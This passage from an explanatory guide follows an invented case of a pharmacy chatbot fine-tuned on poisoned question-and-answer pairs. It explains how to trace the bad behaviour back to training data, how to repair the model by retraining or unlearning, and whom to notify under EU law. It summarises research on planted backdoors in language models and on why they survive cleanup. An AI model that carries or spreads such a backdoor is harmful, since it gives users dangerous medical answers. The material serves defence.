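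In the pharmacy's case, the error persists with memory and retrieval turned off, and with fresh leaflets. The downloaded model and the assistant's second version both warn the customer correctly. The fault therefore lies in the data or settings the chain used to fine-tune the third version.

### From a behaviour to its training examples

The team should first run a text search of the 40,000 question-and-answer pairs for the tablet, its ingredients and blood thinners. This takes minutes and will find an explicit false claim.

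Tracing software is for cases where the harmful examples don't resemble the behaviour. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the software looks for examples that pushed towards the bad answer. A method called TracIn adds up these pushes over several checkpoints saved during training:

influence of *xᵢ* on *f* ≈ −Σₜ *ηₜ* ∇*f*(*θₜ*) · ∇*L*(*xᵢ*, *θₜ*)

Here *f* measures the bad behaviour, *L* is the model's error on example *xᵢ*, *θₜ* are the parameters at checkpoint *t*, and *ηₜ* is the learning rate. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces *L*. If that direction also increases *f*, the example gets a positive score. TracIn avoids the enormous matrix *H* in the standard influence formula, but it requires saved checkpoints.

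The result depends heavily on the choice of *f*. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor that worked 80.9% of the time. Other training examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, so searching for the trigger was not enough to find the poison. They scored each ranking by its AUPRC, which is 1 if every poisoned example comes first and roughly equals the share of poison if the order is random. TracIn reached 0.872 when *f* was the model's score for the relevant answer, but only 0.481 when *f* was the average error over the whole response. When *f* covered only the explanation, TracIn scored 0.104, which was no better than chance. Three other gradient methods scored at most about 0.22.

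Li and colleagues also checked whether the examples they found had caused the backdoor. When they removed the top 10% of examples in the best ranking and retrained the model, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Retraining without the suspect examples gives the most convincing evidence because it tests the cause directly.

The test was still easier than the pharmacy's case would be, because roughly 10% of the test data was poisoned. If 60 of the chain's 40,000 pairs are bad, the share is 0.15%, and many more good pairs could rank above the bad ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that existing tracing methods work poorly on modern language models because the models have so many parameters, and it traces bad answers through the model's internal activity instead.

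*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the link between data and behaviour is harder to trace. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar secure ones on how strongly each pushed the model towards those answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who read the highest-scoring 10% of a large dataset would find about 61% of the insecure examples with the Mistral model and 18% with the Qwen model.

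The method takes little compute because it calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, processing the pharmacy's data would take under three minutes.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated how individual training passages affected a 7-billion-parameter model, then checked the estimates by removing each of 50 passages in turn and retraining. The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.633, and calculating the estimates took 170 seconds for 64 test passages. However, the training set was only 512 passages of 128 tokens. Their software also ran on a 110-billion-parameter model, where its fastest method processed 6.9 passages of 512 tokens a second on four H200 processors. At that rate, 11 trillion tokens of pretraining data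 would take about 100 years, or a month with some 1,200 times the hardware.

Some developers therefore search for similar text instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the standard influence calculation intractable at its scale and retrieves the training passages that most resemble an answer. This search can suggest where to look, but a correct warning about blood thinners may resemble the false answer as closely as the passage that caused it does.

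Tracing is also less reliable after reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method that looked for the behaviour. Users of tracing tools should run the same control, because a tool can score well just by picking steps that changed the model a lot.

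### Choosing a repair

In the invented incident, the text search finds 60 pairs containing the claim that the sleeping tablet is safe to take with blood thinners, all from the contractor. The table compares the chain's options, including options for errors in other layers.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a document or memory note | False text that the assistant reads | Copies, notes saved from the page, and chats that the chain later trains on |
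| Restore an earlier version | A fault that entered the model after that version | Faults the two versions share; the old version's own mistakes |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Bad fine-tuning examples that somebody found | Bad examples that nobody found; a backdoor in the downloaded model |
| Replace the base model | A fault from pretraining or the developer's post-training | Bad fine-tuning pairs, if the chain uses them again |

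The chain can restore the second version at once, because that version answered correctly and was not trained on the contractor's pairs. This gives the team time to retrain the third version from the downloaded model. Training the faulty version further on corrected examples would be quicker, but it might leave part of the fault in place because clean training does not reliably weaken a backdoor.

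How well retraining works depends on how much of the poison the earlier search found. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that unidentified poison brings the trigger back when the model is retrained. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and concludes that a retrained model is not the ideal standard when only part of the bad data is known. If there were 250 poisoned pairs and the chain found 80% of them, the remaining 50 could still be enough for a backdoor. The chain should therefore remove all 9,000 of the contractor's pairs, not only the 60.

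Before release, the team should ask both the repaired model and the faulty one the original question and many rewordings of it. If the faulty model passes, the test can't detect the fault, so a pass by the repaired model isn't evidence that the repair worked.

### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large base model can cost too much to be practical. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without fully retraining it.

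Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. Even under these generous conditions, no method matched retraining across the different attacks.

In one test, 1,250 altered images among 50,000 lowered a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without those images produced 89.2% accuracy. Continuing to train the existing classifier on only the clean images raised its accuracy to 86.7%, but this method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular answers. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the bad examples, left the classifier at 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

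Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unlearning methods failed. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the parameters in a direction almost at right angles to the one clean examples move them in, so more clean training does little to reverse the effect. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations. Most of the methods wrongly appeared to have worked on a common test of forgetting, which checks whether a model still treats an example as familiar.

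The only language model in these experiments was GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's ability to repair a poisoned image classifier can vary greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) found that unlearning can preserve or even strengthen a backdoor.

The best results came when the defender knew the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), unlearning reduced the success rates of five backdoors in language models to between 0% and 5.1%, without much loss of general ability. A rival method, by contrast, cut one model's score on a knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%. Even a 5% success rate may be too high, since a trigger that customers set off 1,000 times a month would produce about 50 bad answers.

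Repairing a model trained on false facts requires restoring the correct facts as well as removing the errors. A pharmacy assistant that forgets the false claim "safe with blood thinners" may still fail to warn about the interaction. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained models on errors about 50 famous people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and then tried to undo the damage. Gradient ascent and a related method removed the errors but did poorly at restoring the correct facts. Methods that train a model to prefer other answers over the false ones restored the facts in most cases.

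Saved checkpoints may improve the results. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint *θ*₀ from before the model met the bad data and fine-tune it on that data alone to get *θ*₁. They then subtract the difference from the final model *θ*:

*θ*(repaired) = *θ* − *α*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀)

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. The method often did better than existing ones, even with checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier. The tests covered facts and books, not backdoors, but they give developers a reason to keep old checkpoints and to record when each dataset entered training.

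*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". Its claim that existing methods often fail against poisoning still relies on the 2024 experiments, and that evidence fits "often" better than "always". Hershkovitz calls unlearning and forensic tracing "immature and costly", which is fair for base models, although tracing within a small fine-tuning set already takes little compute. The chain doesn't need unlearning because it can fine-tune again on its own data. A developer might use unlearning as a temporary repair for a known trigger, provided the repaired model is tested as strictly as a new one.

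### The same incident with and without records

The hours and costs below are invented. In both cases the chain finds the same 60 pairs and pays €50 per hour of work.

| Task | Hours with lineage records | Hours without |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the harm and copy evidence | 6 | 6 |
| Find the layer | 5 | 16, because staff must first work out which downloaded model and settings the third version used |
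| Find the bad pairs | 4 | 30, because there are several dataset files and nobody knows which one the chain trained on |
| Find the affected versions | 1 | 24, to test every version |
| Clean the data | 3, to remove the contractor's batch | 667, to read all 40,000 pairs, because nobody can tell which came from the contractor |
| Retrain and test | 30 | 45 |
| Contact customers | 20, for chats since 16 March | 35, for chats since the assistant's launch |
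| Total hours | 69 | 823 |
| Staff cost | €3,450 | €41,150 |
| Computing cost | €400 | €1,200 |
| Total cost | €3,850 | €42,350 |

Most of the difference comes from reading the 40,000 pairs. Without that task, the second total would be 156 hours, still more than twice the first. The chain could skip the reading and delete only the 60 pairs it found, but it would train again on any other false answers from the same source. With three people reading full-time, the work would take more than five weeks, and pharmacists would have to answer the diverted questions throughout.

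The records don't show whether the contractor's source lied or made a mistake. They let the chain repair the assistant without knowing.

### Whom to tell

The duty to notify depends on the harm, and no single law covers every case of poisoning. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours, so the chain should check which limit applies. An agent that sends customers' details to an attacker causes a personal data breach, and an attacker who changes the agent's stored notes about a customer may cause one too, but a false training pair is not in itself a breach.

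The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity may also apply, since it covers many larger healthcare organisations. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A deployer that finds such an incident must tell the provider immediately. These duties take effect only when the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. If regulators treated the assistant as a medical device, most reports would go through the existing system for such devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, so companies in the chain that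 trace a fault to such a model should send the developer their evidence quickly.

Organisations in the supply chain can still report an incident when no law requires it. They should report a suspected attack to the national cybersecurity agency, and a dangerous answer about medicines to the medicines regulator or the local medication error scheme. A download site can remove a malicious model, as Hugging Face did with the fake Privacy Filter. The AI Incident Database accepts public reports, and MITRE runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents anonymously.

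The chain should also tell the contractor about the 60 bad pairs, since the contractor's other customers may have bought them. It can send hashes of the pairs so that those customers can check for exact copies, and a description of the false claim, which they will need to find reworded copies.
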